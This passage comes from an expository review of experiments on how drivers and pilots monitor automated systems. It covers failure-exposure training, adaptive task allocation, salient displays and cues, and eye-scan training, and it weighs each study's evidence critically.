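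In that experiment, drivers who scanned more systematically were not detectably quicker to take over. This is only weak evidence against assuming that drivers who scan better also respond better. An alert accompanied the failure, so even a driver who had been looking elsewhere could respond to it, and the researchers had analysed gaze during a different event more than three minutes earlier.

Knowing the automation's limits may also help little if someone doesn't recognise a hazard as it develops. In the simulator study *Enhancing Novice Drivers’ Safety in SAE Level-2 Vehicles* (2024), novice drivers took over better in hazardous traffic if they received hazard-perception training as well as training about the system's limits. This fits the idea that looking and judging what one sees are separate steps, and that training can improve the judgment.

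Research on drivers is missing an important test of whether experiencing a live automation failure makes them better at detecting the next one. Roberts and Ebadi tested drivers' responses to situations beyond the automation's limits, but none of the drivers had been exposed to a live failure. Russell and colleagues did expose drivers to one, but did not test how they responded to another.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

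Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, leads to both omission and commission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

The evidence largely agrees that instructions alone often fail to prevent errors. In the two Berlin experiments with published error counts above, all participants were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. Of those who had only this warning, 80 percent made an omission error at the first miss in one experiment, and 20 percent accepted the final false diagnosis in the other. Reading a manual hardly helped Roberts and Ebadi's drivers, and in Volvo's test-track trials some drivers crashed despite explicit instructions about the car's limits.

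Whether the review is right about training depends on what it means by "prevented". Exposure to failures did not eliminate errors in any of the experiments that measured them. But it cut omission errors at the first miss from 80 to 18 percent, and an early failure cut commission errors from about 20 to 5 percent. These reductions are large enough to make training useful. The early failure in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment came during the work and not in training, but this probably doesn't matter, since an instructor could stage the same failure on the last day of a course. A more serious qualification is that each reduction came from exposure to the same kind of failure as the one in the test. An operator trained on misses seems about as likely to follow wrong advice as one with no exposure, and to that extent the review is right.

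### Distrust and fading

The usual worry is that exposing operators to failures will make them distrust a trustworthy system, or that the effect will fade before it is needed. These are opposite problems, but one operator could have both at different times.

It is reasonable to expect this training to make operators distrust automation. A single false diagnosis made trust drop sharply, and training has to include failures at an unrealistically high rate for trainees to encounter any. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the aid missed two of ten training faults. An operator who kept monitoring a highly reliable system as if it missed a fifth of all faults would check too often and have less time for her other work.

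But the results do not clearly show this harm. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust recovered, and the more thorough checking took no measurable extra time. Trust ratings in the 96-driver study did not change significantly after the surprise event. Roberts and colleagues found that 3M training improved trust, and Roberts and Ebadi concluded from the scenarios without hazards that it had not made drivers oversensitive. The narrow transfer in the Berlin experiments also suggests limited harm, because operators who still trust one function after a different one has failed are not rejecting the whole system. However, participants had to work with the automation. Outside the laboratory, a driver who has had a bad scare can switch the system off for good, and these experiments could not detect that.

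Fading seems to me the more serious problem — but the evidence on it covers only short periods.

Reichenbach and colleagues tracked checking over two hours and 20 correct diagnoses, and Bahner and colleagues tracked it over 100 minutes. Checking persisted in both cases, but in the two-hour sessions the groups differed by only one commission error. In the experiment with a week's gap, the training still affected how people handled failures, but the differences in trust it had created disappeared during the three-hour test. None of these experiments followed anyone through months of reliable automation, which a driver or pilot would normally experience between failures.

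If the effect does fade, operators will need to experience failures again periodically. Airlines can arrange this because their pilots regularly return to the simulator. Private drivers are not required to retrain, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) points out in a study of training for partial automation that drivers will not benefit from training they do not use.

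## Experiments on handing the task back to the operator for a while

Switching the automation off for a few minutes during work, so that operators have to do the task by hand, might be an easier way to renew their attention than retraining them periodically. This is one form of adaptive task allocation. Operators don't see the automation fail, so they learn nothing new about its reliability, but they have to watch the display while the automation is off.

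### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested handing a task back to the operator for a while in a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand over three 30-minute sessions. Automation handled a third task, checking engine status, and participants had to notice when the automation failed.

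One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, regardless of how well they had monitored it until then. In another group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set criterion took over. The automation then resumed, while in the control groups it ran throughout.

Every group had a low probability of detecting the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups given a manual period detected significantly more failures after it.

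If only the second group had improved, the result would be hard to interpret. People selected for a bad score tend to do better next time because some of them were unlucky the first time. But the scheduled group also improved, and everyone in it got the manual period, which makes the result much more convincing.

The manual period ended about 50 minutes into a 90-minute programme, so at most 40 minutes of automation followed it. If the benefit lasts no longer than that, a crew on an eight-hour flight might need many such periods. The experiment can't show whether later ones would work as well as the first.

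### Why detection improved

This experiment measured failure detection, not gaze. Participants plausibly detected more failures because they looked at the engine display more often, but that is an inference.

Under the SEEV model, operators would keep looking more often after the manual period only if their expectations had changed. Those expectations may have changed, because someone who has just dealt with engine malfunctions by hand knows that they happen, even if she has learned nothing about how often the automation misses them.

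Ten minutes of finding malfunctions may also have made participants better at recognising them. Practice is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people in the 1993 study detected malfunctions very efficiently when they had nothing else to do, so recognising them was apparently not the hard part. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency.

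A fresher mental model is harder to rule out as an explanation. An operator with a better picture of how the engine readings normally behave could learn more from each glance without glancing more often.

The manual period also interrupted a long stretch of passive monitoring. Participants now had three manual tasks instead of two, so it was hardly a rest, but the change of activity might have been enough to restore their attention. They may also have taken the switch as a hint that the experimenters cared about the engine task.

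These explanations have different practical consequences. If a change of activity is enough, a short break or a different task would work as well as manual control. If the benefit comes from practice, operators could practice before the shift begins. There is a strong reason to interrupt the automation repeatedly during work only if the manual period restores the habit of looking or the expectation that something will happen. An experiment could distinguish these explanations fairly easily by tracking gaze and adding a group that spent the ten minutes on an unrelated task.

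*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer simulation of how monitoring declines and how it recovers when the operator intermittently regains control. According to its summary, researchers have good empirical knowledge of when complacency occurs and when it is prevented, but have lacked a strong psychological theory. That seems right about when monitoring improves, but it overstates how well researchers understand why, as long as the evidence consists of detected failures.

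### Choosing the moment

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list the kinds of trigger a system can use to move a task between operator and automation. The system can react to a critical event (such as the start of an attack), to the operator's performance or to a physiological signal. It can also use a model that predicts when the operator will do badly, or combine several of these methods.

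The fixed schedule in the 1996 experiment is model-based because it relies on a prediction that nearly everyone will be monitoring poorly after 40 minutes of automation. Such a schedule needs no sensors, but it hands the task back at the same time whether or not the operator is alert.

A performance trigger distinguishes between them, provided their performance can be scored. In the 1996 experiment, the researchers had planned the failures and knew which ones each participant had missed. Outside the laboratory, no system can count silent failures that neither it nor the operator has noticed, and real failures are too rare to score anyone on. Designers would have to insert artificial test events or score a related task.

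Scores from a few test events are also unreliable. Suppose a system intervenes whenever an operator has caught fewer than two of the last four test events. An operator who catches 60 percent of such events in the long run will trigger the intervention 18 percent of the time by chance, while one who catches only 30 percent will avoid it 35 percent of the time. More test events would reduce both errors but would also take up more of the operator's attention.

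Physiological signals are available continuously, even when the operator has nothing to do, but a slow heartbeat may indicate either boredom or calm concentration. *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compares a heart-rate trigger with a performance trigger, and complete reallocation of a task with a partial change. Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but the heart-rate trigger combined with the partial change led to nearly 114 percent more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another. A physiological trigger can therefore work well or badly depending on how the system then reallocates the task.

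Gaze is more specific because it at least shows whether the operator is facing the right display. A camera can estimate it with nothing attached to the operator. But an operator can satisfy a gaze trigger by looking at the display without taking anything in, whereas a performance trigger requires them to have noticed something.

### Taking work away from the operator

Adaptive allocation can also move a task from the operator to the automation. This should help if operators miss failures because other work competes for their attention.

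The 2009 experiment tested this with 16 young adults, who supervised a simulated aircraft and a ground vehicle on five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets, steered the ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio calls and pressed a key when they noticed an icon on their map move. Eight icons moved in each mission. In a preliminary experiment without automation, participants noticed 35 percent of these movements, but only 13 percent when a status bar flashed at the same time.

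In some missions, participants did everything by hand. In others, an automated aid took over target identification halfway through. In a third set, it took over only if the participant had noticed less than half of the first four icon changes. The groups of missions did not differ before the halfway point. Afterwards the results were as follows:

| Target identification in the second half | Icon changes noticed | Workload rating (0–100) |
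|---|---|---|
| By hand | 22.6% | 42.5 |
| Automated for everyone | 42.9% | 32.5 |
| Automated only after a poor first half | 57.8% | 23.8 |

The gain from automating the task agrees with the competing-task explanation of complacency. The further gain from making the automation conditional is puzzling. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute it to helping people when they need help, but in 60 of the 64 conditional missions, participants did poorly enough in the first half to trigger the aid. They therefore received the same help at the same moment as in the unconditional missions, and leaving out the other 4 missions did not change the statistical conclusions. So the adaptive rule can hardly explain a difference of 15 percentage points. Either something else differed between the two sets of missions, or the difference was partly chance.

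The experiment is good evidence that operators notice more of what happens on a display, such as an icon moving, when they have less to do. It did not test whether they would notice the target-recognition aid making a mistake.

### Automation that steps in when the driver looks away

In a partially automated car, the driver watches while the car drives. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried the reverse, with the driver driving and the automation taking over only when she looks away from the road. If this works, it removes the monitoring problem, because a person who is steering has an immediate reason to look.

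*Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) compared three ways of steering in a desktop simulator. Each of the 31 participants drove at a constant 70 km/h and changed a CD six times in each drive. In one condition, they always steered manually. In the backup condition, the automation took over the steering after they had looked away for 1.5 seconds and gave it back after they had looked at the screen for a total of 4.5 seconds. In the forced condition, the automation normally steered but switched off after they had looked away for 1.5 seconds.

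The forced condition resembles the way some cars respond to an inattentive driver, by giving back control. It is also the closest of the three to the 1996 intervention, since it returns the task to someone who has stopped monitoring. Drivers' largest deviation from the lane centre had a median of 3.14 metres in this condition, compared with 1.67 metres with the backup and 2.49 metres when they always steered. The difference between forced and ordinary manual driving was not statistically significant. Part of the problem was that the steering wheel had no connection to the simulated wheels during automated driving, so the car's steering could jump to a new angle when control returned.

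The threat of losing the automation also did not keep drivers' eyes on the road. They looked away slightly more in the forced condition than when they always steered. They looked away most with the backup, apparently because they trusted it to steer while they dealt with the CD. Of the 31 participants, 22 liked the backup best and one preferred the forced condition.

A backup can therefore make inattention safer while also encouraging it. That may be an acceptable trade-off if the automation never fails. The automation never failed in this experiment, and there were no obstacles or other vehicles, so the drivers lost nothing by trusting it.

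Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, added failures. They divided 91 students among seven conditions: supervised automation with or without a hand on the wheel, four kinds of backup, and ordinary driving. Everyone also did a number task on a laptop to one side. A fallen tree blocked the road after about a minute, and a stalled motorcycle after about two. The automation detected neither obstacle and gave no warning, so both were silent failures.

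The eye tracker classified drivers who supervised the automation as visually distracted about 75 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those with a backup and 53 percent for those who drove normally. Unlike in the 2018 experiment, the backup did not lead drivers to look away more than in ordinary driving. However, the drives lasted under three minutes, which may be too short for anyone to learn to rely on the backup.

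Among the supervised drivers, 10 of the 13 with their hands off the wheel did not respond to the fallen tree, compared with 2 of the 13 who kept a hand on the wheel. Yet the two groups were distracted for almost the same share of the time, 76 and 74 percent. A hand on the wheel seems to have helped drivers respond without making them look more. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that contact with the wheel keeps a driver prepared to steer, which would fit with nearly all of the responses being steering movements. Only two drivers in each group failed to respond to the motorcycle, probably because the others had learned from the tree to expect trouble. Cabrall and colleagues do not expect such learning on real roads, where hazards are much further apart.

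They also report that drivers with a backup failed to notice or try to avoid the hazard in only 3 of 102 possible cases, against 16 of 52 for supervised automation. This comparison overstates the backup's advantage. The researchers checked steering and braking records for the supervised drivers, but an experimenter watched the backup drivers and judged whether they were aware of the obstacle. Some drivers may also not have reached the second obstacle, a motorcycle roughly 2,300 metres along the route. Drivers whose backup responded to gaze alone covered 1,937 metres on average, because it slowed the car whenever they looked away.

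The collision results were less favourable. Drivers with a backup hit an obstacle 45 times, while the 12 who drove normally never did. In 19 of these collisions, the driver tried to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. Another 18 came from faults in how the parts of the experimental system worked together. The driver was looking at the screen at the moment of contact in 33 of the 45 collisions, so most were not due to a failure to look.

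One type of backup made this worse. To avoid needless interventions, it took over only when the driver was looking away and the car was about to leave the road or hit something. It reduced the share of time under automated control from 56 to 17 percent, and drivers rated the version that displayed its status more highly. But 20 of the 25 drivers who had it hit the tree, compared with 10 of the 26 whose backup responded to gaze alone. A likely reason is that the approaching tree triggered the takeover, and the automation then drove into an obstacle it could not detect.

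Cabrall and colleagues concluded that the more selective backup did not harm safety because it did not increase the time spent off the road. Given the collisions at the tree, that conclusion looks premature. A programming error had also doubled the time limits for looking away and back, and they warn against reading the results as absolute values. The experiment doesn't rule out a good backup, particularly one that yields as soon as the driver steers, but it shows how badly a backup can fail when it takes control from a driver who has seen the danger and cannot overrule it.

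### Confusion and bad timing

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation published since 2000. The average benefit for safety and failure management was modest, at about 0.30 standard deviations, and the confidence interval ran from 0.05, which is close to no benefit, to 0.55. An effect of 0.30 means that the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 62 percent of those without it.

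The average also combines studies that moved tasks in both directions between operator and automation, and it mixes comparisons with fixed automation and comparisons with manual work. The safety category includes tests of what operators knew about the situation as well as event detection and recovery from failures. The estimate therefore only loosely supports the claim that a period of manual control makes people better at detecting silent failures. The 1996 experiment, which is too old to be in the sample, remains more direct evidence.

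Johnson found the largest benefits with triggers based on the operator's state, and the smallest and least consistent benefits with triggers based on performance. An operator may see a performance trigger as a reprimand, or spend effort worrying that the system will step in as soon as she makes a mistake. Some studies reported more fatigue and anxiety with performance triggers than when an event prompted the change or operators made it themselves.

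She also warns of mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about what the automation is doing. Someone who thinks the automation is still checking the engines will not check them. This risk is specific to adaptive allocation, because a fixed division of labour gives people less to keep track of. Displaying who is in control is the obvious remedy, though it gives the operator one more thing to look at. The 2020 experiment tested a backup whose activity was hidden from drivers, in the hope that they would not rely on something they did not know about. Drivers were almost equally distracted with the hidden backup (55 percent) and the visible one (53 percent), so hiding it brought no measurable benefit. In a real car, it would also leave drivers not knowing why the wheel had stopped working.

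The other main danger is handing over work at a bad moment. In a chapter of *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (edited by Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn discuss what the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener called clumsy automation, which gives the least help when people most need it. Their example is the flight management system, which often needs extensive reprogramming during the approach, when pilots are already busy, and does little to even out their work at other times. In an experiment they describe, air traffic controllers with an aid for planning descents had a lower workload when the aid appeared only in heavy traffic than when it was always available or appeared only in light traffic.

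This suggests giving operators manual work in quiet periods and relieving them in busy ones. A schedule set in advance can't do this reliably, because nobody knows when an approach will become difficult. Driving adds another problem, because a driver most needs to be brought back to the task when her eyes are off the road, which is also when she is least able to steer. Something else must get her to look at the road before she can safely take over.

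## Experiments on moving displays and making failures stand out

A well-designed display might get an operator to look at the automated system. Designers can make looking easier by putting the automated task in the middle of the screen, projecting readings onto the windscreen or combining several indicators into one. They can also make changes easier to notice, and a sound or a vibration on the skin can do this even when the operator is looking elsewhere. None of these measures directly changes how often the operator expects the automation to fail.

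### Moving the automated task to the centre

In the early complacency experiments, the automated task was at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the middle, so participants may have missed failures partly because the gauges were out of the way. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested this in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* by putting the automated task in the centre.

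Twelve non-pilots did tracking and fuel management by hand while watching for malfunctions that the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed at 87.5 percent for six of them and alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent for the other six. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions over two days. The experimenters disabled the automation for the last 20 minutes of the fourth session.

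As in the 1993 experiment, participants monitored poorly if their automation's reliability was constant but not if it varied. There was no sign that anyone traded performance on one task for performance on another. Singh and colleagues concluded that putting the automated task in the centre can't prevent these monitoring failures.

This is evidence against the idea that complacency depends only on where operators look, but it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The experiment compared constant with varying reliability, so comparing central placement with a display at the edge of the screen means relying on earlier experiments with other people. Central placement could have improved detection in both groups and left the gap between them unchanged. With six people in each group, a moderate improvement would also be hard to detect.

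Moving a display a short distance on a computer screen saves little effort. For example, moving the gauges from 20 degrees to 5 degrees away from the tracking task lowers the effort score in the NASA program from 0.22 to 0.06. Someone who expects nothing to go wrong has little reason to look at the gauges, even when looking is easy. Participants may therefore have looked only at the tracking task, or they may have looked at the gauges without taking in what they showed. Detection scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

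*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* reports a related experiment in which 11 pilots did tracking, system monitoring and target acquisition. When the target task was automated, its display moved nearer to the monitoring display, farther from it or to a neutral position. The researchers expected pilots to do best when these two displays, which had similar functions, were close together, but the results did not confirm this. Automating the target task reduced tracking error and sped up responses on the monitoring task. With only 11 pilots, the experiment can't rule out a small benefit of location, but its results are consistent with the earlier evidence that reducing competing work helps people monitor.

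A head-up display reduces effort further, but in the pooled simulator studies, pilots who had one missed more of the unexpected events outside the cockpit. For events inside the cockpit, Wickens and colleagues found miss rates of 46 percent with a head-up display and 51 percent without one, which was not a statistically significant difference. None of the events appeared on the head-up display itself, so the studies don't show whether pilots would notice an automation failure displayed there.

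Detection suffered more with a highway-in-the-sky display, which shows the planned route as a three-dimensional path on the instrument panel. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) reported in *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* that pilots using this display missed 55 percent of truly surprising events outside the aircraft, compared with 26 percent without it. They attribute the difference to attentional tunnelling, in which one source of information holds attention at the expense of others. The comparison pools separate studies, although the researchers tried to avoid major differences between the groups, such as novices in one and experts in the other. A display that draws pilots' eyes can therefore make them worse at detecting something more dangerous.

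### Mode indicators in the cockpit

An airliner's automation has many modes, which determine, for example, whether the aircraft will hold an altitude or begin a descent. The flight mode annunciator shows the current modes as short text labels at the top of the primary flight display. Some modes change without any action from the pilot, even when the automation is working as designed. A pilot who misses such a change can be wrong about what the aircraft will do next.

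*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens on how pilots monitor these labels. Twenty airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 for a living made a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator of that aircraft. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and the researchers artificially changed some of the mode labels to see whether the pilots would notice.

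Pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than at indications of what the automation was doing. But not looking explains only part of what went wrong. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that very few of the pilots who looked at inappropriate mode information corrected it.

In one case, the aircraft was in a mode that would prevent it from descending at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure beforehand that it was in the correct mode. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label showing the wrong mode but did nothing about it, and seven apparently did not look at it.

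A more salient label might have raised the number of pilots who corrected the mode from four to about six, even if it had made all 20 look. This rough estimate from the figures above assumes that the four successful pilots were among the 13 who looked at the label, and that the other seven would have responded correctly at the same rate (4 in 13) if they had looked.

Mumaw and Billman suggest that pilots who looked at the mode label but did nothing either did not register the mode or did not understand what it would do. Many were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend. If they read the label correctly but did not know what it meant, a flashing border would not have helped much.

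### Cues at the edge of vision and on the skin

Reading a mode label requires sharp central vision, but people can detect movement and changes in brightness in their peripheral vision. In *Peripheral visual feedback*, Nikolic and Sarter (2001) used this in two new displays. One was a more conspicuous version of the existing mode indicator, and the other was a strip of light across the bottom of both simulator monitors. With either display, participants detected more uncommanded mode changes and responded faster. Neither display interfered with other visual tasks more than the existing indicator did.

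Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes a related experiment by Sklar and Sarter, in which the usual visual cues, a vibrating device on the wrist, or both signaled mode changes to 21 flight instructors. Those with only visual cues noticed 83 percent of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. In one case, pilots with the wrist device responded in about two seconds and those without it in about five. For most other events, responses were about one second faster with the vibration.

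These experiments measured detection, so they do not show whether pilots looked at the mode indicator more often. A pilot can feel a vibration without looking at anything, but then has to find out what has changed, unless the vibration also conveys this.

To test this, the researchers used different cues for two kinds of mode change. The visual cues differed in colour, and the vibrations came on either the inner or the outer side of the wrist. Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, reports that pilots misidentified one of 576 changes signalled visually and seven of 168 signalled by vibration. The visual error rate is misleadingly low because pilots missed a considerable number of these changes and so could not misidentify them. Pilots could evidently still understand a simple code, but telling two changes apart is much easier than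 diagnosing an unfamiliar failure.

Vibration had the largest advantage when pilots were busy managing the automation. But they sometimes missed it when they were moving the controls with the arm that wore the device, and vibration from the aircraft could mask the cue. In a follow-up experiment that Sarter describes, people were worse at detecting a visual cue that appeared suddenly when it was among moving objects of a similar colour, as it usually would be on a modern flight deck.

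The benefits may also be smaller in normal flying because participants in these experiments knew they had to detect mode changes and encountered many of them. The 168 changes signalled by vibration went to at most 14 pilots, an average of at least 12 each. A cue may work less well for a pilot's first mode change in several months, especially if the pilot has forgotten what the cue means.

Wickens and colleagues report that N-SEEV, the extension of SEEV that predicts noticing, fits data from an experiment on mode indicators by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter with correlations above 0.97 for both noticing times and miss rates. They obtained this fit by repeatedly adjusting the model's settings, ending with two fixations a second and a rule that a pilot misses any event he has not looked at within 7.5 seconds. The model therefore counts an event as noticed if the pilot looks at the right place in time.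 That may be reasonable when people are searching for a change, but the nine 747 pilots looked at the wrong mode and left it alone, which is a reason not to use the model to predict whether a failure will get corrected.

*Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019), a Cranfield University study, describes a display that puts green borders around the affected readings, such as airspeed or altitude, after the autopilot changes mode. Pupil Labs, which made the eye tracker, reports that pilots in a simulated landing with unexpected mode changes looked at the augmented display more often but for shorter periods. The borders may have helped them take in the information faster, but quick, shallow checks would produce the same pattern, so the gaze result alone does not show better detection.

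### Displays of what a car's automation can handle

Drivers of partially automated cars also need to know when the automation is about to reach its limits. A display could show this continuously, so they don't have to wait for an alert.

*Understanding and Supporting Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles* (Dengbo He, 2020) examined whether such displays help drivers act before a conflict becomes obvious. In one scenario, a slow tractor on a bend forces the cars ahead of the driver to brake one after another. An attentive driver who sees the tractor can take control or lower the cruise-control speed before the car directly ahead brakes.

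Two earlier experiments in the thesis compared ordinary driving with partial automation. In ordinary driving, people who looked more at early cues such as the tractor were more likely to act on them. With partial automation, whether drivers acted seemed to depend more on how much they relied on the system than on how much they looked at the cues. Getting drivers to look at the road may therefore improve their responses less with partial automation than in ordinary driving, although this is inferred from differences between drivers, not from an intervention that made them look more.

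The third experiment tested displays with 48 drivers in a simulator. The simulated car controlled its own steering and speed, and drivers were free to do another task on a screen. Each driver encountered eight traffic conflicts, four of which required them to intervene.

One group saw only whether the automation was switched on. Another saw up to four green bars on the road ahead. The cruise control could brake at no more than 0.3 g, and the number of bars showed how hard the car in front could brake at the current distance before the cruise control could no longer cope. When the car in front braked, the bars turned orange if the cruise control could handle it. If it couldn't, they turned red and beeps prompted the driver to take over. A third group had the same bars and alerts, plus a small diagram of nearby vehicles, their possible paths and any potential conflicts.

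Drivers with only the capability display took fewer anticipatory actions, possibly because they relied on the automation more. Adding the traffic diagram appeared to help drivers anticipate. The capability display was accurate, and drivers may have learned from it that they could safely leave the traffic to the automation until the alert sounded.

It isn't clear how much harm that did. In half of the scenarios, the automation could avoid a collision by itself, so waiting was sometimes reasonable. But acting early gives the driver more time if the alert fails to come. The simulator software supplied the positions and possible paths of other vehicles directly to the traffic diagram. On a real road, the diagram would depend on communication between vehicles and other equipment, and it could omit the vehicle the driver most needed to see.

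Designers can also change how the automation's functions are grouped. *Eyes Off the Road* (Thondaiman, Omidokun and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements in a simulator with 36 drivers. In the modular arrangement, drivers activated each function separately. The integrated arrangement put all functions under a single control. The hybrid combined speed and distance control but left steering separate. The automation could do the same things in all three.

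Drivers with the hybrid arrangement kept their gaze more steadily on the road and checked the displays less. Those with the modular arrangement spent significantly more time checking the head-up display to see what was switched on. Less checking is a good result if drivers were checking the display only because the controls were confusing.

However, a driver who rarely checks the steering assistance may fail to notice that it has switched off. Because the results concern only gaze, they show that grouping functions can give drivers more opportunity to notice a problem on the road, but not that drivers notice more problems. To test that, researchers could switch off one function without an alert and stage an unrelated road hazard, then compare how many drivers respond to each. A grouping that improved responses to the hazard might worsen responses to the lost function.

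### Guiding the eyes during a takeover

When the automation hands back control, the driver has to decide quickly what to look at. The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness* (2023) used a simulator to test a way of helping drivers make that decision. The cars had Level 3 automation, which monitors the road and lets the driver do other things until it signals the driver to take over.

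During the takeover, the 12 participants encountered a second hazard, another vehicle about to enter their blind spot. In one condition, a red box around the side mirror flashed five times a second for four seconds. In another, the box stayed lit for four seconds, and in a third there was no box. Each participant experienced all three. Drivers were less likely to collide with the second hazard when the box flashed.

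This is more useful than a finding that they looked at the mirror, because avoiding a collision requires a timely response. However, the sample was small, and the participants' average age was 26. They also knew from the takeover request that they needed to act, and the flashing box directed their attention to something specific, whereas a driver supervising partial automation may not know that anything is wrong.

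The location of the cue probably also matters. A box on the mirror draws the driver's eyes towards the hazard, whereas the reminders in Teslas drew them to the car's central screen. A vibration could alert a pilot without adding another display to watch. These designs reduce the risk of distraction, but the system still has to locate the hazard or detect the mode change.

### Failures that the system cannot sense

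The main limit on using salience against silent failures is that automation can't highlight a failure it missed. It can signal a change in its own mode because it has a record of the change, but it has no record of a missed failure. Operators then have to find the evidence on the gauges themselves, and the experiment that put the gauges in the centre did not show that central placement was enough.

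Alerts may make the failures they don't signal more dangerous if people stop looking for them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an operator detects 50 percent of failures without an alert. With an alert, he responds to every failure it signals, but monitors less and catches only 20 percent of the others. If the alert signals 90 percent of failures, overall detection rises from 50 to 92 percent. If it signals only 30 percent, detection falls to 44 percent. The alert has to signal at least 37.5 percent of failures to avoid making detection worse.

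A designer can make an alert detect more failures by lowering its threshold, the amount of evidence needed to trigger it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* distinguishes this threshold from the alert's sensitivity, or how well it separates real events from harmless ones. If sensitivity stays the same, a lower threshold also produces more false alarms. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a real failure, and the alert sounds for 99 percent of failures and 1 percent of normal readings. Only about one alert in 11 would be real, and operators may reasonably become slower to interrupt their work when it sounds.

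One way to reduce this problem is to show how likely it is that something has failed. Sarter describes alarm displays that report a failure as possible, probable or certain. When workload is high, these displays are better than ordinary on-or-off alarms at helping operators decide whether to interrupt what they are doing. But the system still needs some evidence of the failure.

Results conflict on whether salient cues make people neglect other things. Pilots who received peripheral or vibrating cues were no worse at detecting other events, such as nearby aircraft, but drivers with the capability display did less to anticipate conflicts in traffic. The cockpit cues signalled mode changes and gave pilots no reason to stop watching for other aircraft, whereas the driving display came with alerts about the very conflicts that drivers needed to anticipate. If this explains the difference, operators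 mainly stop looking for problems they expect the system to alert them to. The greatest danger would then come from failures that an alert seems to cover but can't sense, and designers should include some of these when they test the alert.

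## Experiments on teaching operators where and when to look

Operators who have to find a silent failure may not know where or how often to look. Scan training tries to teach them this by showing them how skilled people scan.

### How scan training works

Researchers first record where skilled operators look during a task and work out what their scans have in common. They then show learners this shared pattern, usually with an eye-movement modelling example, a video from a skilled operator's viewpoint with a moving circle at the point of gaze. Finally, they show learners recordings of their own gaze so the learners can see where it differs from the skilled operators' gaze.

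A useful description of a scan includes dwell time (the total time spent looking at an instrument), the longest gap between looks, and the order in which the eyes move between instruments. Mumaw and Billman point out that dwell percentages don't preserve when each look happened. Suppose two pilots each spend 10 percent of a 150-second approach looking at the airspeed. One looks for a second every ten seconds, while the other looks only during the first 15 seconds. Their dwell times are the same, but the longest gap is 9 seconds for the first pilot and 135 for the second, and only the first would see the speed fall near the end.

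### Experiments with pilots

Lefrançois, Matton and Causse (2021), in *Improving Airline Pilots’ Visual Scanning and Manual Flight Performance through Training*, followed all of these steps. They had 20 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a full-flight simulator, then grouped them by how well they flew it. For each of nine areas of the cockpit, they took the average share of time that the most accurate pilots spent looking there, and treated anything within two standard deviations of it as efficient. They also identified the four sequences of looks that these pilots used most often:

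| Sequence of looks | Unstabilised pilots | Standard pilots | Most accurate pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, attitude, speed | 4.9% | 8.2% | 13.2% |
| Vertical deviation, attitude, vertical deviation | 7.3% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Lateral deviation, attitude, lateral deviation | 4.7% | 10.5% | 13.4% |
| Longer circuit of eight looks, including engine thrust | 3.0% | 7.1% | 13.7% |

The figures for the most accurate pilots are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose these sequences on the basis that those pilots favoured them. That group would probably have used them most even if scanning had nothing to do with accuracy. But the standard pilots also used every sequence more than the unstabilised pilots did, which the selection doesn't explain.

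About ten months later, 14 of the pilots returned for a short training programme and another manual approach. Seven saw a summary of their earlier flying, a video of their own gaze, and their dwell times compared with the efficient range. They also watched a gaze video from one of the most accurate pilots. The other seven received general guidelines on monitoring, a video from basic training, and a video of an approach from another pilot's viewpoint that didn't show where he was looking.

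The gaze-trained pilots came to scan more like the most accurate pilots, and they flew the approach better than the control group. Watching an approach from the pilot's seat can't alone explain the difference, because the control group did that too. However, only the gaze-trained group received feedback on their own speed, deviations and touchdown point. A pilot who learns that he touched down too far along the runway may correct this without changing how he scans.

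In an experiment with novice pilots, those who watched an expert's gaze began to scan like experts, but the researchers found no improvement in their manual flying. Lefrançois and colleagues may have had a more encouraging result because airline pilots already know what to do with a reading, or because the programme included personal feedback.

Gaze-based training has helped some less experienced pilots, though. In *Improving the tactical scanning of student pilots* (2022), five pilots in the control group lost control of the aircraft when flying on instruments, but none who received the training did. The groups also differed significantly in how far they strayed from the intended altitude and rate of climb.

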